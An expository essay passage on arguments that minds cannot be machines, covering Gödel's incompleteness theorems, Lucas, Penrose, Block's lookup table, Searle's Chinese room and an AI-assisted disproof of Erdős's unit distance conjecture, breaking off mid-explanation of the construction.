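A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of proof explicit enough for a machine to check whether a proof follows them. One example is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. Adding that statement as an axiom creates a larger system, which has another statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, stresses that the theorem covers both very weak systems of arithmetic and very strong systems of set theory.

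Gödel constructed a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in this system". He began by giving every formula and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Whether a given proof proves a given formula then becomes a question about their numbers, which a system that can do arithmetic can express.

The harder part is getting a statement to refer to itself. Suppose the formula "x is even" has the number 5012. Putting this number in place of x gives the statement "5012 is even". Write diag(5012) for the number of that new statement, and do the same for every other formula that contains x. Now take the formula "the statement with number diag(x) has no proof", and let its number be *u*. Putting *u* in place of x gives G:

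> The statement with number diag(*u*) has no proof.

But diag(*u*) is the number of the sentence produced by putting *u* into formula number *u*, and that sentence is G. So G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

Suppose the system did prove G. The proof would have a number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G. It would then have proved that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and so G is true. (Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that the system can't disprove G either. J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.)

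The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and most of the problems with Lucas's argument come from it.

### Lucas's argument

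Lucas reasoned as follows:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and of starting assumptions.
2. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
3. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
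4. A person standing outside the system can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine cannot do everything a mind can do. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The argument applies to machines that make random choices, as long as they choose only between valid steps. Lucas also considered a defender of mechanism who adds the Gödel sentence to the machine, or builds in a routine that keeps adding new ones. Each change produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must first present a definite machine, and the critic then looks for something it cannot do.

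Turing had already discussed this objection in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that each success is only a "petty triumph" over one machine, which some other machine could match. Lucas answered that he was not arguing about who was superior. He agreed that the question was "niggling, even trivial", but argued that if a mind can do anything that a given machine can't, then the mind is not that machine. This reasoning is valid, but the whole argument then depends on the fourth step, which requires that the person can actually answer the question.

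### What the machine can prove too

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the main reply in 1960, when he criticised a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Someone who follows Gödel's reasoning learns only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent, which Gödel's reasoning does not establish.

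In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, David Chalmers (1995) considers a formal system that proves only truths and captures our powers of reasoning. We could prove that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but we could prove neither the Gödel sentence itself nor the system's consistency. Nothing we know about ourselves conflicts with this. A system that matches a human mathematician might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody can tell by looking at such a system whether it will ever contradict itself.

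Even when a system has a short description, it can be hard to tell whether the system is consistent. Koellner considers adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show this, and Peano arithmetic can carry out that calculation, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system is consistent. Knowing that the system is consistent therefore amounts to knowing that the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew before the proof of November 2026.

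Lucas had anticipated the difficulty about consistency. He argued that we must assume we are consistent if we are to think at all, and that we can in a sense decide to be consistent by withdrawing one half of any contradiction we find. He thought informal arguments for our own consistency were legitimate, even though no formal proof is possible. Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people reject most of what they hear, so human contradictions are more like malfunctions than rules.

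That is a reasonable answer to Putnam's suggestion. But a policy of removing contradictions doesn't show that none remain, and a machine could follow the same policy. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, had turned out to be inconsistent. In his game, the critic also has to see that whatever machine the mechanist presents is consistent, and a general trust in human reason doesn't establish that for an unfamiliar machine.

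Near the end of the article, Lucas came close to arguing that a system able to produce new mathematics is no longer a mere computer. He allowed that a very complex machine might begin to do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it. "But then it would cease to be a machine," he wrote, and its builders would have created a mind. By this he meant that nobody could work out its behaviour from its construction and starting state, even in principle. Lucas did not distinguish between behaviour that nobody programmed and behaviour that nobody could work out, but language models meet only the first condition. Nobody programmed their proofs into them, yet an engineer could in principle recompute their output, so they are still machines by his definition, whatever they prove.

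### Gödel's either-or

Even if Lucas could beat every machine whose consistency he could recognise, people might still be machines whose consistency they cannot recognise. Paul Benacerraf raised this possibility in 1967, suggesting that we may be machines without being able to find out which ones. In his rejoinder, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises. This was a substantial concession, because Lucas had opened his first article by writing that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove mechanism false.

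Gödel had reached a more careful conclusion in a lecture at Brown University in 1951. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that people could ever prove, given unlimited time and paper. People can prove only truths, so the machine is consistent, and by the incompleteness theorem there is a mathematical truth that it never produces. People could then never prove that truth, or disprove it, since it is true. So Gödel held that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical questions, including some about equations in whole numbers, that no proof people could conceive will ever settle. He allowed that both alternatives might be true, and he called it a "mathematically established fact" that at least one of them is.

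As Koellner recounts, Gödel privately believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no question is beyond human reason, but he did not think he could prove it. He hoped a proof would become possible once someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. In the lecture he also said that a mind that was in fact a machine would be unable to understand its own functioning completely and would mistake this inability for boundlessness.

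Gödel thought that either alternative counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it can't be the working of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. If some questions are absolutely unsolvable, people cannot have created mathematics, because a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". This premise is hard to accept. Turing's reply to Lovelace was that people can know a rule without knowing its consequences, and this is true even of rules they invented. For example, people invented the rules of chess, but nobody yet knows whether White can always avoid losing.

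### Knowing that one is a machine

The logician William Reinhardt formalized this debate in the 1980s by writing down principles for an ideal mathematician's knowledge and asking which claims about being a machine were compatible with them. Let $K$ stand for what the ideal mathematician can know and $F_e$ for the theorems of machine number $e$. Three claims about $K$ and $F_e$ sound alike but are quite different.

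| Claim | In symbols | Compatible with the principles? |
|---|---|---|
| I am some machine | $\exists e\,(K = F_e)$ | Yes, as Reinhardt proved |
| I know that I am some machine | $K\,\exists e\,(K = F_e)$ | Yes, as Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 |
| There is a particular machine that I know I am | $\exists e\,K\,(K = F_e)$ | No, as Reinhardt proved |

The last two claims differ in the way that knowing some lottery ticket will win differs from knowing which one will. The last claim leads to a contradiction. A mathematician who knew that they were machine 17, and that everything they can know is true, could infer that machine 17 is consistent. But machine 17 can't prove its own consistency, and the mathematician is supposed to be machine 17. Koellner suspects that Lucas and his followers saw a sound informal argument against the last claim and mistook it for an argument against the first.

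The principles describe an idealized mathematician who knows every truth of logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, draws every conclusion that follows from what they know, never knows anything false, and knows that they know whatever they know. Koellner points out that most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, so no real person is like this. He makes these assumptions to help Lucas's side, since the more the mathematician knows, the easier it should be to show that no machine can know as much. The principles still don't rule out mechanism.

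But Reinhardt's and Carlson's results show only that nobody can refute mechanism from these principles alone, not that people are machines. Someone may still find a further principle that makes a refutation possible, though Koellner finds it hard to see what else Lucas's side could be relying on.

In Reinhardt's theory, the mathematician knows that whatever they know is true. Samuel Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, removed this principle, kept the rest, and constructed a machine that knows exactly which program it is, using a standard theorem that lets a program refer to its own code. The machine knows only truths, but it does not know that it does. So a truthful machine can know which program it is, or it can know that it is truthful and that it has some program, but it can't have both kinds of self-knowledge in full.

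### Penrose's two arguments

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in 1989 and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that thinking depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he looked for them in quantum effects inside brain cells.

Penrose phrased his conclusion more cautiously than Lucas had. He argued that mathematicians don't use any "knowably sound" procedure, where a sound procedure is one that leads only to truths. Koellner and Chalmers both accept this, but mathematicians might still use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. To exclude that, Penrose argued that any such procedure reduces to axioms and rules that we could check one at a time, and that surely we wouldn't rely on a rule that looked dubious to us.

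Chalmers objected that the procedure might not look like a set of axioms at all. It might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original. This objection has aged well. Language models are neural networks, and nobody can read through their billions of numbers and see that they will lead only to truths. (In fact they don't, which is one reason to have a proof checker examine their proofs.)

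Penrose's other argument is cleverer, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. In Chalmers's simplified version, it runs:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is that of a formal system F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound, and it stays sound if I add the statement "I am F". Call the enlarged system F′.
3. I can therefore conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
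4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But once I have made the supposition, my reasoning is that of F′. I both can and cannot reach the sentence, so the supposition was false.

Strictly, this shows only that I can't *know* that I am F. That would still be remarkable, since it would mean that we could never learn from brain research which system we are.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is to assume that I know my own reasoning is sound. He shows that even being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction. Let H be the sentence "I do not believe H", which one can construct in the same way as Gödel's G. If I believed H, I would notice that I believed it, and so I would hold contradictory beliefs. I am certain that I never do that, so I conclude that I don't believe H. But that is what H states, so now I do believe it. The same contradiction would arise for an immaterial soul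 that was certain of its own consistency and could reason about its beliefs in this way. Penrose was right that his assumptions contradict each other, but he rejected the wrong one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly thinks the simpler argument naively assumes that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes.

Logicians have since examined how Penrose used the concept of truth. He applies "true" to sentences that themselves contain the word, and without restrictions this also permits the liar's sentence, "this sentence is not true". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if truth is unrestricted. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, removes that problem with a carefully restricted theory of truth, but the argument is then invalid. Within that theory one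 can prove Gödel's either-or, but can neither prove nor refute either half. Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan, replying in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejected, but still find the argument partly inconclusive. After more than sixty years of attempts, nobody has derived from Gödel's theorems that mechanism is false.

### Intuition, ingenuity and patience

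Koellner deliberately leaves creativity out of his papers. He compares what an ideal mind and an ideal machine could produce in the long run, when even the British Museum algorithm finds every theorem of its system. The dispute over creative mathematics is about systems that find proofs within days or weeks.

In a 1939 paper on repeatedly adding axioms to a system to make up for its incompleteness, Turing described mathematical reasoning as combining "intuition and ingenuity". By intuition he meant judging that something is true without consciously reasoning it out. By ingenuity he meant arranging statements, and perhaps diagrams, so that each step needs only a judgement that nobody would doubt. Vincent Runge (2026) recalls the passage in an AI-written appendix to *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*.

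Gödel's theorem is about intuition, because no fixed set of rules settles every question, and someone who wants to go further has to judge that a new axiom is true. But once the axioms are fixed, the theorem does not limit the search for proofs from them. Turing noted that one could list all the proofs and search the list for the desired theorem, which replaces ingenuity with patience. Nobody has enough patience for this, so what matters is how much a machine could reduce the patience needed.

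Gödel put this question to the mathematician John von Neumann in a letter of 20 March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956). Von Neumann had cancer and died the following year. The letter begins with wishes for his recovery, then asks about a machine that takes a formula $F$ and a number $n$ and determines whether $F$ has a proof that is $n$ symbols long. Such a machine is easy to build, because it can try every text of that length. Let $\Psi(F,n)$ be the number of steps it needs, and let

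$$\varphi(n) = \max_F \Psi(F,n)$$

be the number of steps for the hardest formula. Gödel asked how fast $\varphi(n)$ grows for the best possible machine.

Gödel knew that the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of length $n$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. If it grew only in proportion to $n$, or even to $n^2$, the consequences would be "of the greatest significance". For example, with an alphabet of ten symbols there are $10^{100{,}000}$ texts that are 100,000 symbols long, but $n^2$ is only ten billion. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish ten billion steps in ten seconds.

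Gödel wrote that a fast enough search for proofs would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". Turing's result of 1936 would still stand, since a machine that found no proof of up to $n$ symbols could not exclude a longer one. But one could choose $n$ so large that, if the machine found nothing, further thought would be pointless. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* reports that in 1921 the logician Heinrich Behmann predicted a general method for proving theorems would turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Turing had ruled out such a method, but Gödel noticed that the search would have nearly the same effect.

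Gödel thought such a fast machine was entirely possible. He knew of finite problems in arithmetic where a better method cuts the work from $N$ trials to about $\log N$ steps, and he wondered whether testing if a number is prime was another such problem. A primality test published in 2002 takes a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits.

The question is still open for proofs. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect that it can't. If they are right, no machine like the one in Gödel's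 letter exists. Even if they are wrong, the fastest method might be useless in practice, because a method that takes $n^{100}$ steps on a problem of size $n$ also counts as quick.

### Why the letter fits the dispute better

A mathematician who proves a theorem from the usual axioms of set theory could in principle write out the proof in full formal detail, and a machine listing all formal proofs would eventually reach it. So incompleteness does not put any such theorem out of a machine's reach, however creative its discovery was. Incompleteness concerns statements that have no proof in the system, and people cannot prove those in the system either.

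A few such statements matter to mathematicians. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. People can settle it only by accepting a new axiom, and they disagree about which one to accept, so any advantage they have over machines here has not produced an agreed answer. Mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms leave the question open, and a machine could find that proof too.

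The letter concerns how much computation it takes to find a proof, and on that measure the British Museum algorithm, EQP and a language model differ enormously. Gödel's $\varphi(n)$ is not quite the right measure, though, because it counts the steps for the hardest formula. A machine might fail on formulas that nobody will ever care about and still find most of the proofs people want. Runge proposes a more practical measure, the set of statements that a machine has at least a certain chance of proving with a given amount of computation. One can estimate this set by testing the machine on known theorems it has not been given before.

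The answer to Gödel's question would also affect what we can infer about whoever finds a proof. If his fast machine existed, one fixed procedure would do for mathematics in general what Wang's program did for the propositional theorems in *Principia*. Its designer would have specified the steps, and most people would call it a mere computer. A hard proof would then be no better evidence of intelligence than a correct logarithm. If no such machine exists, no general procedure finds every proof quickly. A person or program that often finds hard proofs must then be using features particular to the theorems it works on, such as their resemblance to earlier results or signs that one approach is more promising than another. Using such features is a large part of what people have meant by mathematical ability.

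Runge's appendix suggests that programs which learn from existing proofs have already acquired part of intuition. This is plausible if intuition means sensing which step to try next. It is much less clear if intuition also includes judging that a new axiom is true, as it did for Turing, because a proof checker cannot confirm that judgement. Gödel left the axioms to people when he described his fast machine. Someone would also have had to think of the questions, since the machine only answered yes or no.

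## Stored answers and the Chinese room

Gödel's fast proof machine would have settled every question of a certain kind, and most people would still have called it a mere computer. In the early 1980s, the American philosophers Ned Block and John Searle made a similar argument about conversation. Each imagined a system that could reply sensibly to anything without understanding a word. Block's system looks up its replies in a table, while Searle's follows a program.

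### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) first tried to improve on Turing's imitation game because he thought human judges were unreliable. They might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a stupid one. For example, a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking about them, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and considered the view that a system is intelligent, meaning able to think or reason, if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

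He then described a machine that has this capacity:

1. Programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type within an hour. The list is finite because there are only finitely many things to type.
2. They keep each series in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
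4. When the person types sentence C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of and put in. The machine is close to the one Descartes called morally impossible, which would have a separate arrangement for every occasion.

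If Block is right about the toaster, two systems could give equally sensible replies to every possible remark even though only one of them thinks. The difference would have to lie in how they produce the replies. Block calls this view *psychologism*. It doesn't require an intelligent being to work the way people do. Block argued that if we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent because their psychology was unlike ours. His argument excludes only systems that look up stored replies.

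Block supported this claim with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against one and the white pieces against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that Jones is brilliant. The table is a little different, because its programmers never hear the questions. Block also held that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing is so simple.

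### How large the table would be

A string of 100 characters is only a sentence or two, but the $10^{143}$ such strings that made McCarthy's machine too slow would also make a table of stored answers too big to build. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to hold $10^{63}$ strings.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so this count is unfair to Block. English is so predictable that, on a common estimate, each additional character only doubles the number of likely texts. That makes about $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ likely texts of 100 characters, but the number reaches $10^{80}$ at about 266 characters. Block's rough figure for an hour of conversation was $10^{1500}$. He suggested saving space by using Basic English, which has 850 words, but this doesn't help enough. *GAZP vs. GLUT* puts the number of possible conversations with twenty remarks of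 ten words each at $850^{200}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{585}$.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a table could keep up a conversation if it were as large as physics allows. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) imagined storing one bit in every region of space $10^{-35}$ metres across, throughout the universe. Even with a generous allowance, this gives $10^{200}$ bits, which would run out after about 670 characters. That is less than a minute of talk. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) added that signals need time to cross such a machine, so a very large one can't answer promptly. His calculations give these limits:

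| Assumption | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Storage fills the universe and access is instant | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| Signals travel no faster than light | about 27 seconds |
| The same, with a stricter physical limit on storage | about 18 seconds |
| A machine one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The limits hardly change with the size of the machine because each extra character doubles the size of the table. A universe ten times as wide has room for a thousand times as much storage, but that is enough for only ten more characters.

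The same reasoning applies to language models. If a model consists of a trillion 16-bit numbers, a table of conversations with the same amount of storage could only cover about the first 44 characters, or nine words. A model can memorise many passages from its training text, but it cannot be replying to people from a list of complete conversations.

### What good replies reveal

A judge sees only a few conversations, and a small table might happen to cover those. Shieber answers this objection with the *interactive proof*, an idea from computer science in which someone tests a claim by asking questions that the other side can't predict. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it will handle three quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 conversations the chance is about 1 in $10^{27}$. So a machine that keeps succeeding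 almost certainly has a general capacity, and no machine small enough to exist could have that capacity by storing all the answers. The calculation depends on varied questions, because if the judge asks only common ones, a small table might cover them all.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that because the table is finite, a computer could in principle run it and pass Turing's test. A sceptic such as Penrose would therefore have to claim that passing takes an impossible amount of time or memory. (The fluency of language models is now strong evidence against that claim, at least for ordinary conversation.) Aaronson also reports a bolder argument, that any program compact enough to exist and able to pass the test must represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. He finds this argument very interesting but doesn't endorse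 it. It would mean that one system has a mind and another with exactly the same replies does not, *because* the first is more efficient.

His caution seems right, because being compact is not enough. A multiplication table for all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about $10^{20}$ entries, while the rules for long multiplication fit on a page. Someone who multiplies such numbers correctly must therefore be using a method, but one of de Prony's clerks could use it without knowing why it works.

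Block had expected the complaint about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single counterexample refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible to build. Anyone who amends the definition to exclude systems whose storage or search grows exponentially accepts Block's main point, because the amendment is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubted that the amendment would work. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in your body could answer as you would without storing any conversations, and he thought it arguably wouldn't be thinking. This example is much less convincing than the table. According to Shieber, Block later said that his similar claim about a machine that simulates a person's mental processes went too far.

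Block and Shieber disagree less than their titles suggest. Shieber grants that the table is possible in principle and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He also says he has answered only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed. A doctor can diagnose appendicitis from its symptoms even though the illness is an inflamed appendix, not the symptoms. Similarly, good replies can be strong evidence about how a system works without being what intelligence consists of.

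### Why a new proof cannot come from a table

Mathematics offers a way to rule out stored answers without counting conversations. If nobody has found a proof of a theorem, nobody can have put one into a table, so a system that produces a correct proof must have got it in some other way. People must check that the proof is new, since a model's training text might include it in an obscure paper. If Block's table were made by accident, it could contain an undiscovered proof, but a random string of 1,000 characters has about one chance in $10^{1431}$ of matching any given text. A computer could also have filled the table by searching for proofs beforehand, but then we would need to explain the search rather than the table.

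A proof is also better evidence than a Turing test transcript for people who weren't there. Shieber points out that the transcript should convince only the judge who chose the questions, because everyone else has to trust that nobody arranged them in advance. Anyone with the right training or software can check a proof, but outsiders still have to trust the account of where it came from, because the text doesn't show how much of it a person supplied.

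A machine that didn't look up its answer in a table may still have produced it without much intelligence. The program EQP found its proof of the Robbins conjecture by search. A model might recombine ideas from papers it has learned from, as critics said of an AI result on the unit distance problem in May 2026. And one new proof shows only that the system hadn't stored that answer, so it might still recite most of its others. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of how the system works internally, like the evidence researchers have obtained for a model adding 36 and 59.

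Block's argument doesn't decide whether search or recombination is enough for intelligence. He expected people to make an intelligent machine by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems. The intelligence would then belong to the machine rather than its makers, just as ours doesn't belong to our parents. But he admitted he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires.

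### The room

Searle (1980) had a much broader target in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He wanted to show that no program, however rich, is enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but the program could answer such questions because it had general information about restaurants.

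Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. They are background information, a story and questions about the story, though he doesn't know this. He follows rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program. Searle argued that if he doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing this, neither does the computer.

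The man in Searle's room is what Turing called a paper machine. De Prony's clerks had already produced correct logarithms without understanding them, and Searle extended the point to a whole language. He concluded that a program has *syntax*, or rules for handling symbols, but no *semantics*, because the symbols are not about anything for the system itself.

Searle's story is persuasive partly because it makes the work seem easy. If a model has a trillion numbers and uses each once for every short piece of text it produces, a person doing one multiplication a second would need over 30,000 years for each piece. That makes it less obvious that we can judge what such a process would amount to by imagining the scene, though it doesn't refute Searle.

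### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many people answer that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He responded that the man could memorise the rules and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders suggested that he would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if taking in and putting out information were enough for understanding, his stomach would count as understanding things too.

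The memorising argument depends on the assumption that if the man can't understand Chinese, nothing going on in him can. This inference isn't generally safe. Suppose he memorises a chess program written entirely in numbers and follows it without knowing that it has anything to do with chess. He couldn't tell anyone how a bishop moves, but the process he carries out would win games. Searle could reply that winning at chess takes no understanding, so the example doesn't prove that the Chinese system understands. But it does show that Searle needs a further reason to say it doesn't. He made the same complaint about his critics, who in his view simply insisted that the system must understand because it passes the test.

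Despite his table, Block did not side with Searle. He thought that some symbol-handling systems of this sort would be intelligent, and he distrusted intuitions about little men inside machines. He cited a thought experiment by the philosopher William Lycan, in which you shrink to the size of a molecule and stand inside someone's brain. Watching the molecules bounce around, you might find it absurd that they could together produce an experience.

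Supporters of the robot reply accept that shuffling symbols is not enough and propose connecting the computer to the world. If it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols for hamburgers would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the man in the room could do this job too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would move the limbs, but he wouldn't know either fact. Stevan Harnad's *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) develops the robot idea into a "Total Turing Test", which a machine passes only if it can do everything people can do with words and their bodies. Harnad considers the test immune to Searle's argument because the machine would have to pick out the objects its symbols refer to, but he holds that even passing this test can't guarantee a mind.

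The robot reply is less helpful in mathematics, since a camera cannot observe a prime number. Searle did apply his argument to arithmetic, writing that a computer which prints "4" has no idea that it means 4. But what the computer lacks is harder to identify in arithmetic than in the hamburger case. People learn what "prime" means from a definition and from working with examples, and a system that proves new theorems about primes can do both. A defender of Searle can still insist that the definition is just more symbols for the computer.

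### Searle's machines

Searle thought that people are machines. When asked whether a machine could think, he answered, "We are precisely such machines," and he held that only a machine could think. He allowed that people might build a thinking machine, perhaps from different materials, if they could reproduce whatever it is about the brain that causes understanding. But he denied that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. He considered understanding a biological product like milk, which a computer simulation of a cow would not produce.

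Some of Searle's critics proposed simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that the man in the room could do this by opening and closing the valves of an enormous set of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

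This comparison works only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated addition gives a real sum, and a proof found by a computer is a real proof, whatever went on inside. So someone who defines intelligence by achievement can accept Searle's whole argument and still call the system intelligent. The argument matters only to those who think that intelligence requires understanding, and by their standard no amount of new mathematics would show that the system is intelligent. Searle conceded that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but only until we learned that it was running a program.

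The reply that people are machines too does not easily answer Searle, because he accepts that they are machines in the physical sense. He was even willing to call brains digital computers, since he thought almost anything can be described as running some program. But he denies that running a program is what makes people understand, so even proof that a computer could reproduce everything a person does would not change his mind.

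The reply does succeed against someone who thinks "intelligent machine" is a contradiction in terms. That used to be a common view, and Rapaport notes that a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary still had a definition on which machines are unintelligent. He thinks most people no longer see a contradiction. To answer Searle, a defender of intelligent programs would have to show that people think because of the computations their brains perform, not because of what brains are made of.

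## The unit distance problem, May 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its language models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The answer could not have come from a table like Block's. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the conjecture for almost eighty years, and most expected it to be true.

### How often one distance can repeat

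Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine points spaced an inch apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In general, a row gives $n-1$ pairs and a square grid gives about $2n$.

Erdős found that a grid does better if the chosen distance is longer than the gap between neighbouring points. (Anyone can then shrink the whole picture until the chosen distance is 1.) For example, a step of 1 across and 2 up has length $\sqrt{5}$, because $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Eight different steps from a point have this length, but only four have length 1. Some longer distances do better still:

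| Squared distance | Steps of that length from a point | Pairs in a grid of 100 by 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19,800 |
| 5 | 8 | 38,808 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | 72,144 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | 98,176 |

The primes 5, 13 and 17 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and each further prime of this kind doubles the number of steps. But the steps also get longer, so more of them lead off the edge of the grid. In a grid of 10 by 10 points, a distance of $\sqrt{65}$ gives 144 pairs, while a distance of 1 gives 180. The grid therefore has to grow with every new prime, and because the primes get larger, each doubling needs a bigger increase in grid size than the last.

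With the best choice of distance, Erdős obtained about $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, because $\log\log n$ grows without limit, although extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better and that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows. If so, the average number of points at distance 1 from a given point could grow forever, but it would eventually fall below any fixed positive power of $n$, even $n^{0.001}$.

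The best proven upper limit is about $n^{4/3}$, from 1984. Most experts thought the true value was much lower, partly because mathematicians had shown that something like Erdős's conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. By 1995, Erdős was offering $500 for a proof or disproof.

### Letting the number system grow

The disproof depends on why primes matter in the grid. Write the point $a$ across and $b$ up as the complex number $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$. When $a$ and $b$ are whole, these numbers are called Gaussian integers, and multiplying two of them multiplies their lengths. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system, such as $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$ and $13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$. To make a step of length $\sqrt{65}$, one picks a factor from each pair and multiplies them:

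$$(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i, \qquad (2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i.$$

With $t$ primes there are $2^t$ ways to choose, and turning each result through right angles gives four steps.

Erdős's construction keeps this number system and adds primes. Another option is to enlarge the system, for example by including $\sqrt{3}$, so that its members are $a + bi + c\sqrt{3} + di\sqrt{3}$. In this larger system 13 splits further, because it also equals $(4+\sqrt{3})(4-\sqrt{3})$. It then has four prime factors in two mirror-image pairs, which give four combinations instead of two. But each number has four whole-number coordinates instead of two, so a collection big enough to contain the steps needs many more points.

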